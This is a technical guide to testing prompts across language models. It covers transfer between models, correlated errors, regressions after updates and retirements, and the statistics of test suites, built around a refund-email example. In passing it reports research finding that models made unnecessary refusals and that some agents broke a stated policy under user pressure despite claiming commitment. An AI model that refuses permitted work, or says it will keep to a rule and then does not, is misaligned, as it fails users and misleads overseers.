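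Artificial tests can make a ban in a prompt seem unnecessary. *LatentMD* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 never wrapped its whole answer in a code fence on a grid of artificial test prompts, but did so on 6.2% of prompts from real use. Even at that rate, 20 real prompts would produce no fully fenced answers about 28% of the time (0.938²⁰).

A feature that forces the output into a fixed format avoids the problem, but it reduced Gemma's accuracy on the mathematics questions, so a developer who uses one should recheck the amounts.

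### How well tuned prompts carry over

Most researchers who study transfer instead tune a prompt for one model, run it on others and compare the scores. The comparison is useful to developers who have to switch models because a company has withdrawn the one they use. The results are mixed, partly because the studies use different standards of comparison.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic optimiser to tune a prompt for each of 11 models, then ran every prompt on every model. The task was to decide whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. On average, prompts tuned for another model gave 1.4% lower accuracy than an ordinary, untuned prompt. A prompt tuned for one model could also work well on a second model even when the second model's prompt failed on the first.

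About 90% of the individual answers stayed the same. With 400 test items, changes in the other 10% could shift the accuracy of any one pair of models by two or three points through chance alone, so the average over all the pairs is more reliable than the result for any one pair.

The chess study, from October 2026, was more encouraging. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt for each of seven models and ran it on the other models, which gave 49 pairs. Puzzle accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

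However, the baseline was the untuned prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", which was easy to improve on with more detailed advice. The researchers also chose each prompt by its score on the same 559 puzzles they used to measure transfer, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

A prompt that greatly improved the model it was tuned for didn't necessarily help others. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a system that picks a move from a list instead of writing text, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% average of the best optimiser working on DeepSeek directly.

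Wang and colleagues compare a transferred prompt with the best prompt for the new model. If *A*(*M*, *p*) is the score of model *M* with prompt *p*, and *p\*_s* and *p\*_t* are the best prompts for the source and target models, the transfer gap is

Δ = *A*(*M_t*, *p\*_s*) − *A*(*M_t*, *p\*_t*)

This can't be positive, because no prompt can beat the target's best one. So the losses in this study don't contradict the gains in chess.

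The main examples come from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. o3, a stronger model than GPT-4o, solved 92.3% of the problems with a prompt tuned for GPT-4o and 98.4% with its own best prompt. Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.7% with another model's prompt and 79.5% with its own. The paper attributes that other prompt to GPT-5 in its introduction and to GPT-4o in its results. GPT-5, by contrast, scored only 2.4 percentage points lower with Llama's prompt than with its own.

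GPT-4o had scored 91.1%, so a developer who moved from GPT-4o to o3 would have seen a slight improvement and had no reason to suspect that the old prompt was lowering o3's score.

Wang and colleagues built PromptBridge to close such gaps. It finds good prompts for both models on practice tasks, has a language model summarise how the prompts differ, and uses the summary to rewrite other prompts. With a rewritten prompt, Llama's score rose from 68.7% to 79.9%. This is slightly higher than its score with the best prompt found by searching on Llama itself, so that search had evidently missed a better one.

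### Do models prefer the same prompts?

In *S2LPP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that small and large models tended to prefer the same prompts for answering questions and for other language tasks. They used small models to choose prompts for larger ones, and report that the method worked across fourteen models. The method would save a developer money, but the finding suggests that a smaller relative of the first model may share its preferences and so reveal less about them.

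Other research has found less agreement between models. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models' rankings of prompts agreed only weakly, scoring 0.238 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. In another study, researchers reordered the worked examples in a prompt, and the rankings of those orders by a small and a large model had a correlation of just 0.05. The order of examples may have a less predictable effect than the wording of a template, which could explain part of the disagreement with S2LPP.

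How well a prompt transfers between models also depends on the kind of instruction. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* used 128,000 labelled items and found that instructions about meaning transferred reliably, while those that enforced an output format needed adapting. When a prompt fails on a second model, the developer should therefore check for a format problem first.

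### What transfer scores leave unmeasured

These studies measure how well prompts tuned for one model work on others, not how often a second model reveals a hidden assumption. A lower score could have any of the four explanations. Benchmark tasks also usually have a definite right answer, whereas the shop's developer hasn't yet decided what the right answer is. And a prompt might transfer perfectly because every model makes the same unstated assumption.

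*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. A model spec is a company's description of how its models should behave. The researchers looked for situations where models disagreed and checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published spec. All five broke the spec 5 to 13 times as often in situations with high disagreement. Many of these situations exposed direct conflicts between the spec's principles.

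Sometimes the models responded very differently but every response complied with the spec, which means the spec gave too little guidance on which response was better. Comparing the models revealed this underspecification, but it didn't show how many gaps went unnoticed because the models responded alike. The result also may not carry over to the refund prompt, which is four sentences with one narrow purpose, whereas a spec is a general document about behaviour.

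A more direct experiment would start with complete prompts, delete known requirements, and count how many deletions a second model exposed. Yang and colleagues' prompts would suit this, because we know which requirements each one omits. Their 65% figure doesn't measure how often a second model exposes a missing requirement, because it mixes differences between models with differences between prompts.

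### Why agreement is weak reassurance

The main weakness of this method is that it can miss assumptions the models share. For the last email in the shop's table, both models return 40 and pass, although the customer paid in euros and the output doesn't include a currency. Language models learn from much of the same public text, and their makers train them to respond in similar ways, so they are likely to share many assumptions.

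*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If they had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across these questions. Some of the questions may have a faulty answer key, which would also make good models agree on a "wrong" answer, but that is unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

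Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for shared errors. Suppose two models judge whether statements are true, and they wrongly accept false ones at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. If their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false statements that both accept is

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each model accepts 25% of the false statements and their errors are independent, both accept the same false statement about 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 13%.

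Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. A correlation of 0.26 would lower the shared errors in this example only to 11%. Replacing one model with another that makes half as many errors would lower them to about 8%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

Their measurements on 15 open models from five families show the same weak effect. They used simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether it treats a statement as true. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false statements, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With a second type of classifier, mixing families made the result slightly worse, at 8.9% instead of 8.4%. These figures concern true-or-false statements, so they are only a rough guide to how models fill gaps in a prompt.

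Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine LLM judges gave about as much information as two independent judges. This would happen if the average correlation between the nine judges' errors were about 0.44, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2.

Models can also agree more without becoming more accurate. When Chlenski and colleagues replaced their plain prompt with optimised ones, a measure of agreement between models rose from 0.39 to 0.48, but prompts tuned for one model slightly lowered the average accuracy of the others. If a new version of the refund prompt makes four models agree, the developer still needs to check the amounts against the shop's accounts.

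### Choosing a second reader

A weaker model fills fewer of the gaps in a prompt, so it can expose more of them. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, while Llama 3.3 met about 37%. But a weaker model also fails for lack of ability, so the developer has more failures to sort through. Testing on a weaker model is most useful for short, simple tasks, where ability is unlikely to be the problem.

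If a stronger model fails where the first one passed, the problem is probably in the prompt or the interface. But a stronger model may also guess what the developer wanted and pass, without revealing that the prompt left it out. Gorbett and colleagues' formula favours accurate models because every statement they used was either true or false. But when a prompt doesn't specify the currency, even the most capable model can't determine which one the shop meant.

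A model from another family is a sensible default because its developers trained it differently, but models from the same family can be informative too. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex behaved in opposite ways on the everyday questions. In the study of model specs, disagreements between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet exposed many unnecessary refusals.

Two models are still too few to support general conclusions. Vera Zúñiga measured how adding a few words of text affected whether models got stuck repeating a single token. In two models, the added text moved the result in the same direction in all 18 tests, but two of the next seven models did not follow this pattern. A prompt that works on two models may not work on a third, as Alfageeh and colleagues also found with shortened prompts.

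A colleague who knows nothing about the project can find different problems. The developer could give them the refund prompt and a dozen emails, ask them to write the outputs, and have them mark every point where the instructions made them guess. A dozen emails might take half an hour, so this won't cover many cases, and a person won't wrap the output in code fences as a model might. People also fill gaps without noticing, so someone from the same shop may assume dollars, as the developer did. Someone who deals with customers in several countries is more likely to stop at "Please refund the 40 I paid" and ask which currency it means. A model has no obvious way to ask, because the refund prompt's output has only two fields.

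## Retesting when the model is replaced

Trying a prompt on a second model is optional, but developers usually can't avoid having the first one replaced. The company that hosts a model can change it behind the same name (a *silent update*) or shut it down so that every request to it fails (a *retirement*). A developer can also choose to upgrade to a newer model. In all three cases, the earlier test results describe a model that the application no longer uses.

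A *regression* is a behaviour that used to pass a test and now fails it, and *regression testing* means rerunning old tests after a change to find regressions. Programmers do this when they edit their own code, but a prompt can also regress when the model is replaced, even if the team using it hasn't edited anything.

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) tested four prompts for detecting toxic comments on five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. By November 2023, OpenAI had silently updated the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo twice. Between the March and June versions, the simplest prompt's accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while the accuracy of a prompt with two worked examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. A more detailed prompt did best on each of the four older models, but on the newest it scored 8.7 percentage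 points below the prompt with examples.

Only 41 of the 1,000 comments in that set were toxic, so a program that labeled every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the prompts. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the models detected toxicity, but they do show that a single update can help one prompt and harm another for the same task.

### What an average hides

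Here are invented results for a version of the refund prompt that has no rule for emails with two requests.

| Email | Amount the shop wants | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please refund the $40 I paid" | 40 | Pass | Pass |
| A request for $40 for a kettle and a $10 delivery fee | 50 | Pass | Fail |
| Three broken mugs at $12.50 each, one of them already refunded | 25 | Fail | Pass |
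| "I want my money back" | null | Pass | Pass |

Both models score 75%. The new one is better at arithmetic, but it doesn't add the two sums in the second email. If *g* items start passing, *l* items stop passing and there are *n* items in all, then

change in accuracy = (*g* − *l*) / *n*

Here that is (1 − 1) / 4 = 0, although the result changed for half the emails.

Average accuracy can rise while some individual answers get worse. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, 88% of the model updates that raised a prompt's accuracy also made at least one correct answer wrong. Regressions can also occur mostly on one kind of input. In a second dataset of discussions among programmers, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set.

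The same thing happens with much newer models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 benchmark items, running each item 50 times on each model. They counted an item as better or worse only if its pass rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Upgrade | Type of item | Change in average | Items better | Items worse |
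|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
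| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

These shares are probably higher than they would be in most applications. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and most of the shop's emails are easier.

The size of the fall in following instructions also depends on the grader. It was 3.9 points with a strict grader but only 0.04 points with one that tolerated differences in surface formatting, so nearly all the loss was in the exact form of the output.

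### More literal models

Model companies' migration guides show that even a small upgrade can require some work. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes Claude Opus 5 as a "drop-in upgrade" for Claude Opus 4.8, but lists two changes that can break existing code.

The most important change for prompts in these guides is that newer models follow instructions more literally. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, the model doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or guess at requests that nobody made, particularly at lower effort settings. If the refund prompt says to include delivery fees in the amount, an older model might also include gift-wrapping fees, which the shop wants to refund too. A more literal model would leave them out, and the developer would discover that the prompt never mentioned them.

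Models that follow instructions literally can also expose instructions that the developer didn't really mean. Anthropic's example is a code-review prompt with the instruction "only report high-severity issues". Earlier models reported some lesser bugs anyway. Sonnet 5 may find the same bugs but leave out the ones it rates as minor, so its recall (the share of real bugs that it reports) can fall even if it has become better at finding them. The old prompt depended on the hidden assumption that the model would not follow this instruction strictly.

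Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming the prompt for a lower score, but a developer can check this explanation. Anthropic suggests asking the model for every issue, with a severity and confidence level for each, and then filtering the list. If recall recovers, the old instruction caused the drop, but if it doesn't, the new model may be worse at the task.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than OpenAI's earlier models and is more likely to ask for clarification where they would have made an assumption. This is useful when a person is there to answer, but the refund prompt's output has no place for a question. OpenAI offers wording that tells the model to infer what the user wants and carry on, but with it the model might go back to assuming dollars. The shop would do better to add a third field, such as "needs_review", where the model can report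 a missing currency.

Instructions that compensated for an old model's weakness can become harmful. Most of the following examples come from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, and the one about progress summaries comes from the Sonnet 5 guide.

| In the old prompt | What may happen on a newer model | Anthropic's advice |
|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often | "Use this tool when..." |
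| An order to verify the answer | Claude Opus 5 checks too much, which costs time and tokens | Delete it |
| A long warning against bullet points | Claude Fable 5.1 leaves out structure that the content needs | Delete or shorten it |
| A demand for a progress summary after every three tool calls | Claude Sonnet 5 already gives regular updates | Try deleting it |
| The first words of the answer, written in advance by the developer | Claude 4.6 and later models return an error | Ask for the format directly or use a schema |

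The last row could affect the refund prompt. Developers used to write an opening curly bracket at the start of the model's answer to prevent introductory remarks. On a newer Claude model, a request that does this fails outright, so the developer finds out quickly.

One cause of these outdated instructions may be how companies improve their own products. An O'Reilly article reports an observation that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Code gets shorter after each model release and then grows again. The suggested reason is that Anthropic first corrects unreliable behaviour with an extra instruction, then trains the next model to behave correctly without it. Other developers' prompts still contain their own corrections, which nobody removes. *The Problem Is Prompt Debt* (2026) warns that quick fixes written for GPT-4o can fail in new ways on another model.

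The guides give few measurements, so a developer can't tell how often a given problem occurs. The changes also don't all go in one direction. Claude Opus 5 writes longer answers than its predecessors by default, while Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates during long tasks. Anthropic recommends that developers treat advice that names one model as measured on that model, and retest it before using it on another.

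### The procedure

1. Freeze the test suite, including the inputs, the expected outputs and the graders.
2. Run the unchanged prompt several times on the old model and the new one, and save every output.
3. List the items whose results changed, and read the outputs for those that got worse.
4. Repair the prompt with the smallest edit that deals with the cause.
5. Run the whole suite again, including the items that hadn't changed.

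Developers can easily forget to keep the graders fixed. If they move an LLM judge to a new model at the same time as the prompt, either change could cause a different verdict. The developer should use the old judge for the comparison, then regrade the saved outputs with the new judge to see how its verdicts differ.

OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* recommends changing the model name first and keeping the current reasoning effort, so that any difference comes from the model. Sometimes other settings have to change too. Sonnet 5, for example, no longer offers a temperature setting. It also splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 does, so a length limit that suited the old model may cut off the new one's output.

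A single run per model gives a poor list of regressions. Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 runs at random for each item and model, and found 175 cases in which a right answer became wrong. Only 87 of these were clear regressions across all 50 runs. The single runs also missed 115 of the 202 clear regressions. Running every email 50 times would be expensive, but the shop could run each one five times and then rerun only those whose results seem to have changed.

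Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar inputs (*slices*), because individual answers change too often to test separately. For the shop, the slices could be emails with two requests, emails without an amount and emails about purchases in euros. The developer should also test requirements that the prompt doesn't state, since Yang and colleagues found that these regress about twice as often as stated ones.

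Asking the new model whether it will follow the instructions is no substitute for running the tests. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models from different companies the same role, rules and memories, and asked how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the policy in every run. When a simulated user then pushed them to break a rule, they complied with the policy in 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1% of runs. The differences between models are small, and the one between the second and third is barely distinguishable from chance, but the models' stated commitments did not reveal that any of them would fail.

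The developer can repair the prompt using the same experiments as for a failure on a second model, such as stating a suspected assumption or deleting an old workaround. OpenAI advises against tidying unrelated parts of the prompt during an upgrade and recommends checking that each added passage has a real effect. Without this check, the new prompt may collect workarounds that cause trouble at the next upgrade.

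### One company's migrations

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, Tursio, twice retested its prompts for a new model. Tursio's product lets employees search a business's databases by asking questions in ordinary language. The prompts turn each question into database operations, such as filtering, grouping and sorting.

Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire that model, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI then gave three months' notice that it would retire that model too, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

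With the old prompts, GPT-4-32k passed 100% of the company's tests, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. If GPT-4.1 failed at the same rate on real questions, it would get about 20 in every thousand wrong. The comparison can't show whether the newer models were better at anything, because the team had refined the prompts until the old model passed every test, so no model could score higher.

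Many failures involved things the prompts hadn't stated. When a question asked about a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 often left out the instruction to sort the results by date. It also had trouble with relative dates such as "last three months". Both newer models invented column names and mistook a column called TIMES_LATE for a date or time. Instead of using the required format, GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned a message such as "could not find", which the next program couldn't read. OpenAI had warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred".

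The old prompt for extracting filters had a few short instructions and some examples. The new one specifies the exact output format, how to separate multiple filters, what to return when there are none, and when to correct a customer's typos. It also includes an instruction to infer columns the question only implies. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

That result shows the team repaired the failures it knew about, but the same tests had guided the repairs. One worked example in the published prompt contains a request for records between January 2018 and August 2009. Its filter keeps the dates in that order, so no record could match. The team could evidently pass the tests without fixing this error.

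Tripathi and colleagues' original tests covered only existing uses, so they built a separate *test bed* of 110 questions drawn from hundreds of customers' workloads. The easy questions combine basic operations. The moderate ones reword the easy ones and include questions that had failed before. The hard ones require operations that the question only implies, including those that broke when the model changed. For each new model, the team runs the test bed, fixes the prompts that fail and repeats until everything passes. It then runs the original tests, and if any fail, it adds similar questions to the test bed and starts again.

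The first migration took a couple of months, and the team says this procedure cuts the work to a couple of weeks. The work probably went faster partly because the team had practice and because GPT-4.5-preview and GPT-4.1 failed in similar ways. Writing good questions still took a lot of time because it required a detailed understanding of the data.

### How many developers retest

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, looked for evidence of migrations on GitHub by matching 5,139 commits (recorded code changes) to official retirements of models and services by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two people read a sample of 300 commits and agreed that only 62% were real migrations away from the retired model. The rest included updates to documentation and lists of models.

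Of the 3,933 commits that concerned models already shut down, 72% came after the shutdown date. Real migrations were less common among commits made before shutdown, and after correcting for this, Kim estimates that 82% of real migrations came after it. The two readers classed 40% of the post-shutdown migrations in their sample as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure.

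Some failures went unnoticed because the application caught the error and kept running. One program that identified dog breeds from pictures answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

A keyword search suggests that 8% of the 5,139 commits changed a prompt and only 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Even if all those mentions came from real migrations, only about 7% of real migrations would include one (4.5 / 0.62). Kim concludes that most developers rename the model without measuring the effect.

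Commit messages can't show whether developers retested their prompts. A developer may run a full suite and write only "update model name", and some teams' tests run automatically after every commit. Even when a message mentions a suite, it doesn't show that the suite was any good. The code gives somewhat higher figures, since 11% of the commits added an assertion or a line about evaluation, but such a line may check only that the model responds. The two readers also didn't check how accurate the keywords for prompts and evaluation were. The study covers only public projects whose commit messages name the retired model, so companies with private code may test more.

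The late dates are stronger evidence of a problem. Once the old model has shut down, a developer can no longer run it next to the new one, and has nothing to compare the new outputs with unless somebody saved the old ones.

### Pinning a version

A developer can avoid silent updates by *pinning* the application to a particular snapshot of the model. The tests then remain valid for longer, and the developer can choose when to upgrade. A model's name doesn't always show whether the version is pinned. Older names often include a date, as in claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the undated name gpt-6-astra as that model's default snapshot. The developer should check the company's documentation, and can run a few test emails every day to catch unexpected changes.

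Pinning only postpones the problem, because the provider will eventually retire the pinned version. According to Kim, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. A pinned version can also cause a failure if everyone forgets about it. Kim's readers found this in 6 of 118 real migrations, though they agreed with each other less often on this question than on the others.

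Skipping a model version doesn't necessarily make the later upgrade harder. In Xu and Wu's mathematics tests, 23% of items clearly changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 24% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 15% changed between GPT-5.4 and Sol, because some changes cancelled out. For instruction following, the direct upgrade changed 24% of items, compared with about 20% for each separate step. A developer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have had fewer changes to handle in total, but would have gone without its improvements.

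Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with the companies' retirement lists and raises an error before the shutdown date. A calendar reminder would be enough for a small team if it leaves time to run the test suite while the old and new models are both available.

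## How much a passed test shows

A prompt can pass every test in a suite and still make mistakes. If the refund prompt got one email in 150 wrong, it would pass 300 random emails in a row about 13% of the time.

### The rule of three

If a prompt fails on a share *p* of inputs, *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the failure rate that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

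(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%. At that rate, a shop that receives 100,000 emails could still make 1,000 mistakes. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the developer would need 3,000 tests without a failure.

A few failures raise the bound less than one might expect:

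| Failures in 300 tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

These bounds hold only if the test emails are a random sample of the shop's mail and didn't influence the prompt. If three emails fail and the developer adds a rule for them, a clean second run on the same 300 emails doesn't justify the 1% bound, because the developer has fitted the prompt to those emails. The developer would need a clean run on a fresh batch. The perfect score that Tursio reached after repairing its prompts has the same weakness.

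### Why ten paraphrases aren't ten tests

A developer who has only 100 emails can have a model write ten versions of each and run 1,000 tests. But if the prompt handles one version of an email correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so the later versions add less information than new emails would. Survey statisticians have a correction for this. With *m* versions of each input and a correlation *r* between results for the same input,

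effective number of tests = total tests / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0, the versions are as informative as separate emails. If *r* is 1, all versions of an email pass or fail together. Here is what 1,000 clean tests on 100 emails are worth:

| Correlation *r* | Effective tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Writing more versions of each email soon adds little. With *r* at 0.5, twenty versions of each of the hundred emails give as much information as 190 independent tests, and no number of versions can raise that above 200. With ten versions of each email, adding a second hundred emails would double the figure from 182 to 364.

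The correlation, *r*, is roughly the share of the variance that doesn't come from wording. In the earlier example of four emails with five versions each, wording accounted for 26% of the variance, so *r* would be about 0.74 and the 20 tests would count as about five independent ones. A developer can't estimate *r* when every test passes, because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is to assume that *r* is 1 and count only the emails.

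The same correction applies whenever tests resemble one another. A model asked to write 50 test emails from angry customers may write much the same email 50 times. Repeated runs of one email are also related, and they don't test how the prompt handles other emails. Paraphrases and repeats still help show whether wording matters, but they can't replace varied inputs.

### Wording or chance?

Running each version of a prompt several times on the same input separates the effect of wording from luck.

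Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, which cover science at PhD level. They ran each question 100 times with each of four prompt versions, for 158,400 runs in all. The baseline version specified a format for the answer, and a second omitted that instruction. The other two began "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". The answers varied even though every run used a temperature of 0, the steadiest setting.

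The models' scores depended on how often they had to answer a question correctly for it to count. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o got about 30% of the questions right in all 100 runs, about 36% right in at least 90, and nearly half right in a majority. The researchers point out that the first figure isn't significantly better than the 25% expected from random guessing, but 25% is too high a baseline for that standard. A guesser would have to pick one option per question and stick to it for all 100 runs to score 25%. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost certainly score zero.

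Politeness made a large difference to accuracy on some questions. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with "Please" than with "I order you", and another question 63 points less often. The researchers didn't correct for having compared 198 questions, about two of which should differ significantly at the 1% level by chance. But of the 20 differences they list, 17 would remain significant at the 5% level after a strict correction that divides the threshold by 198.

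Across all the questions, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The researchers compared the two wordings six times, once for each combination of model and standard, and found only one significant difference. The share of questions that GPT-4o mini got right in a majority of runs was 6.6 percentage points higher with "Please".

Without the format instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in every run fell by 8.6 percentage points, but the share it got right in a majority of runs did not clearly change. Occasional failures by the grading script to read an answer would produce the same pattern, so the model's answers may not have been any worse.

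These models are old, and the questions were very hard for them. A capable model sorting refund emails should be steadier. Still, the experiment shows why a few repeats aren't enough to judge a single input. If an email passes half the time with both versions of a prompt, and the developer runs each version *k* times, chance alone will usually keep the two pass rates within

1.96 × √(0.5 / *k*)

of each other. That is 14 points for 100 runs, 35 points for 16 and 62 points for five. With five runs per version, the developer could easily have missed even the largest swings in the Wharton study.

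*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends 4, 8 or 16 outputs per test item instead of one. That is enough for an average over many emails but not enough to show a moderate effect on one of them. As after a model update, the developer can do extra runs only for the emails whose results seem to differ. The developer probably can't predict which emails those will be. *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), a follow-up by the Wharton team, again found large swings on individual questions and no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompts.

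### Comparing two versions of a prompt

To find out which of two prompts is better overall, the developer should run both on the same emails and look only at those where one prompt passes and the other fails, because the rest don't show which is better.

If the versions are equally good, each changed email is as likely to have got better as worse, like a coin toss. With *d* changed emails, of which *b* went in the less common direction, the probability of a split at least this uneven is

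2 × Σ_{k=0}^{b} C(*d*, *k*) / 2^*d*

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* emails from *d*. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Here are two invented results for 200 emails:

| | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that got better | 12 | 30 |
| Emails that got worse | 2 | 20 |
| Emails that didn't change | 186 | 150 |
| Pass rate, old and new version | 85% and 90% | 85% and 90% |
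| Probability of such a split by chance | 1.3% | 20% |

The pass rates are identical, but only the first result is good evidence that the new version is better. Comparing the pass rates without the pairing would have given a probability of about 13% in both cases. With the paired test, even if five emails change and all five get better, the probability is 6%, so the developer needs at least six changes in the same direction to get below the usual 5%.

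Several paraphrases of the same email should count as one item. The developer can average the results for each email and then compare the two prompts with a permutation test, as Meincke and colleagues did with their questions. A program swaps the two prompts' results on a random selection of emails, recalculates the difference between the prompts' averages, and repeats this thousands of times. If the swapped data rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

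The developer also has to choose the emails fairly. Trying a new prompt only on the emails that the old one failed will show an improvement even if the prompts are equally good. For example, if ten emails each pass 70% of the time and all happened to fail on one run, about seven will pass on the next run with no change to the prompt.

Published advice on prompts deserves the same scrutiny. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* reports experiments on seven models that retested techniques that were supposed to improve reasoning, such as asking the model to reread the question. The benefits didn't replicate reliably.

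### How many variants are enough?

No single number of paraphrases is enough for every prompt. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and five paraphrases of each, written by GPT-4o mini. They always took the model's most probable answer, so random sampling did not affect the results. On average, a model chose more than one answer across the six wordings for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The share of questions with a single answer fell with each added paraphrase, including the fifth.

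Like correct-on-all accuracy, that share can never rise as paraphrases are added. The researchers take the steady fall as a sign that the paraphrases kept their meaning, but paraphrases that changed the meaning would produce a fall too. They acknowledge that the paraphrases need further checking, including by hand. The result does show that a developer who stops at two or three paraphrases will miss some of the changes that a fourth or fifth would reveal.

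It also shows that consistent answers can be wrong. Six models had nearly identical scores of about 24%, probably because they chose the same option whatever the question. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51). Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79).

A more recent study, *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026), seems to suggest that small samples are enough. The researchers varied the politeness, spacing, punctuation, capitals, length and sentence form of factual questions. They used six measures of how much a model's behaviour changed, including changes in its confidence and in the wording and meaning of its answers. To choose a sample size, they drew 500 random samples at each of several sizes, from 4 to 128 questions, and checked how much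 the estimates varied. Five of the six measures had levelled off by 16 questions.

But the 16 were questions, each with many variants, so the result doesn't show how few variants a developer can use. The measures also describe typical instability, and the researchers warn that measuring rare or worst-case failures may require larger samples.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, offer a way to work out the number for a particular test set:

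1. Choose a margin of error and a confidence level. They suggest one percentage point and 90%.
2. Decide which changes to the prompt should leave its meaning the same.
3. Run a cheap model on many random versions, such as 100, and treat the average as the true score. Then find the smallest number of versions whose average usually falls within the margin.
4. Run the other models on that many versions, and report the spread as well as the average.

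The number depends on both the model and the test set, chiefly because scores vary more between versions in some cases than in others. For versions drawn at random, a standard approximation for 90% confidence is

*n* ≈ 2.7 *σ*² / *ε*²

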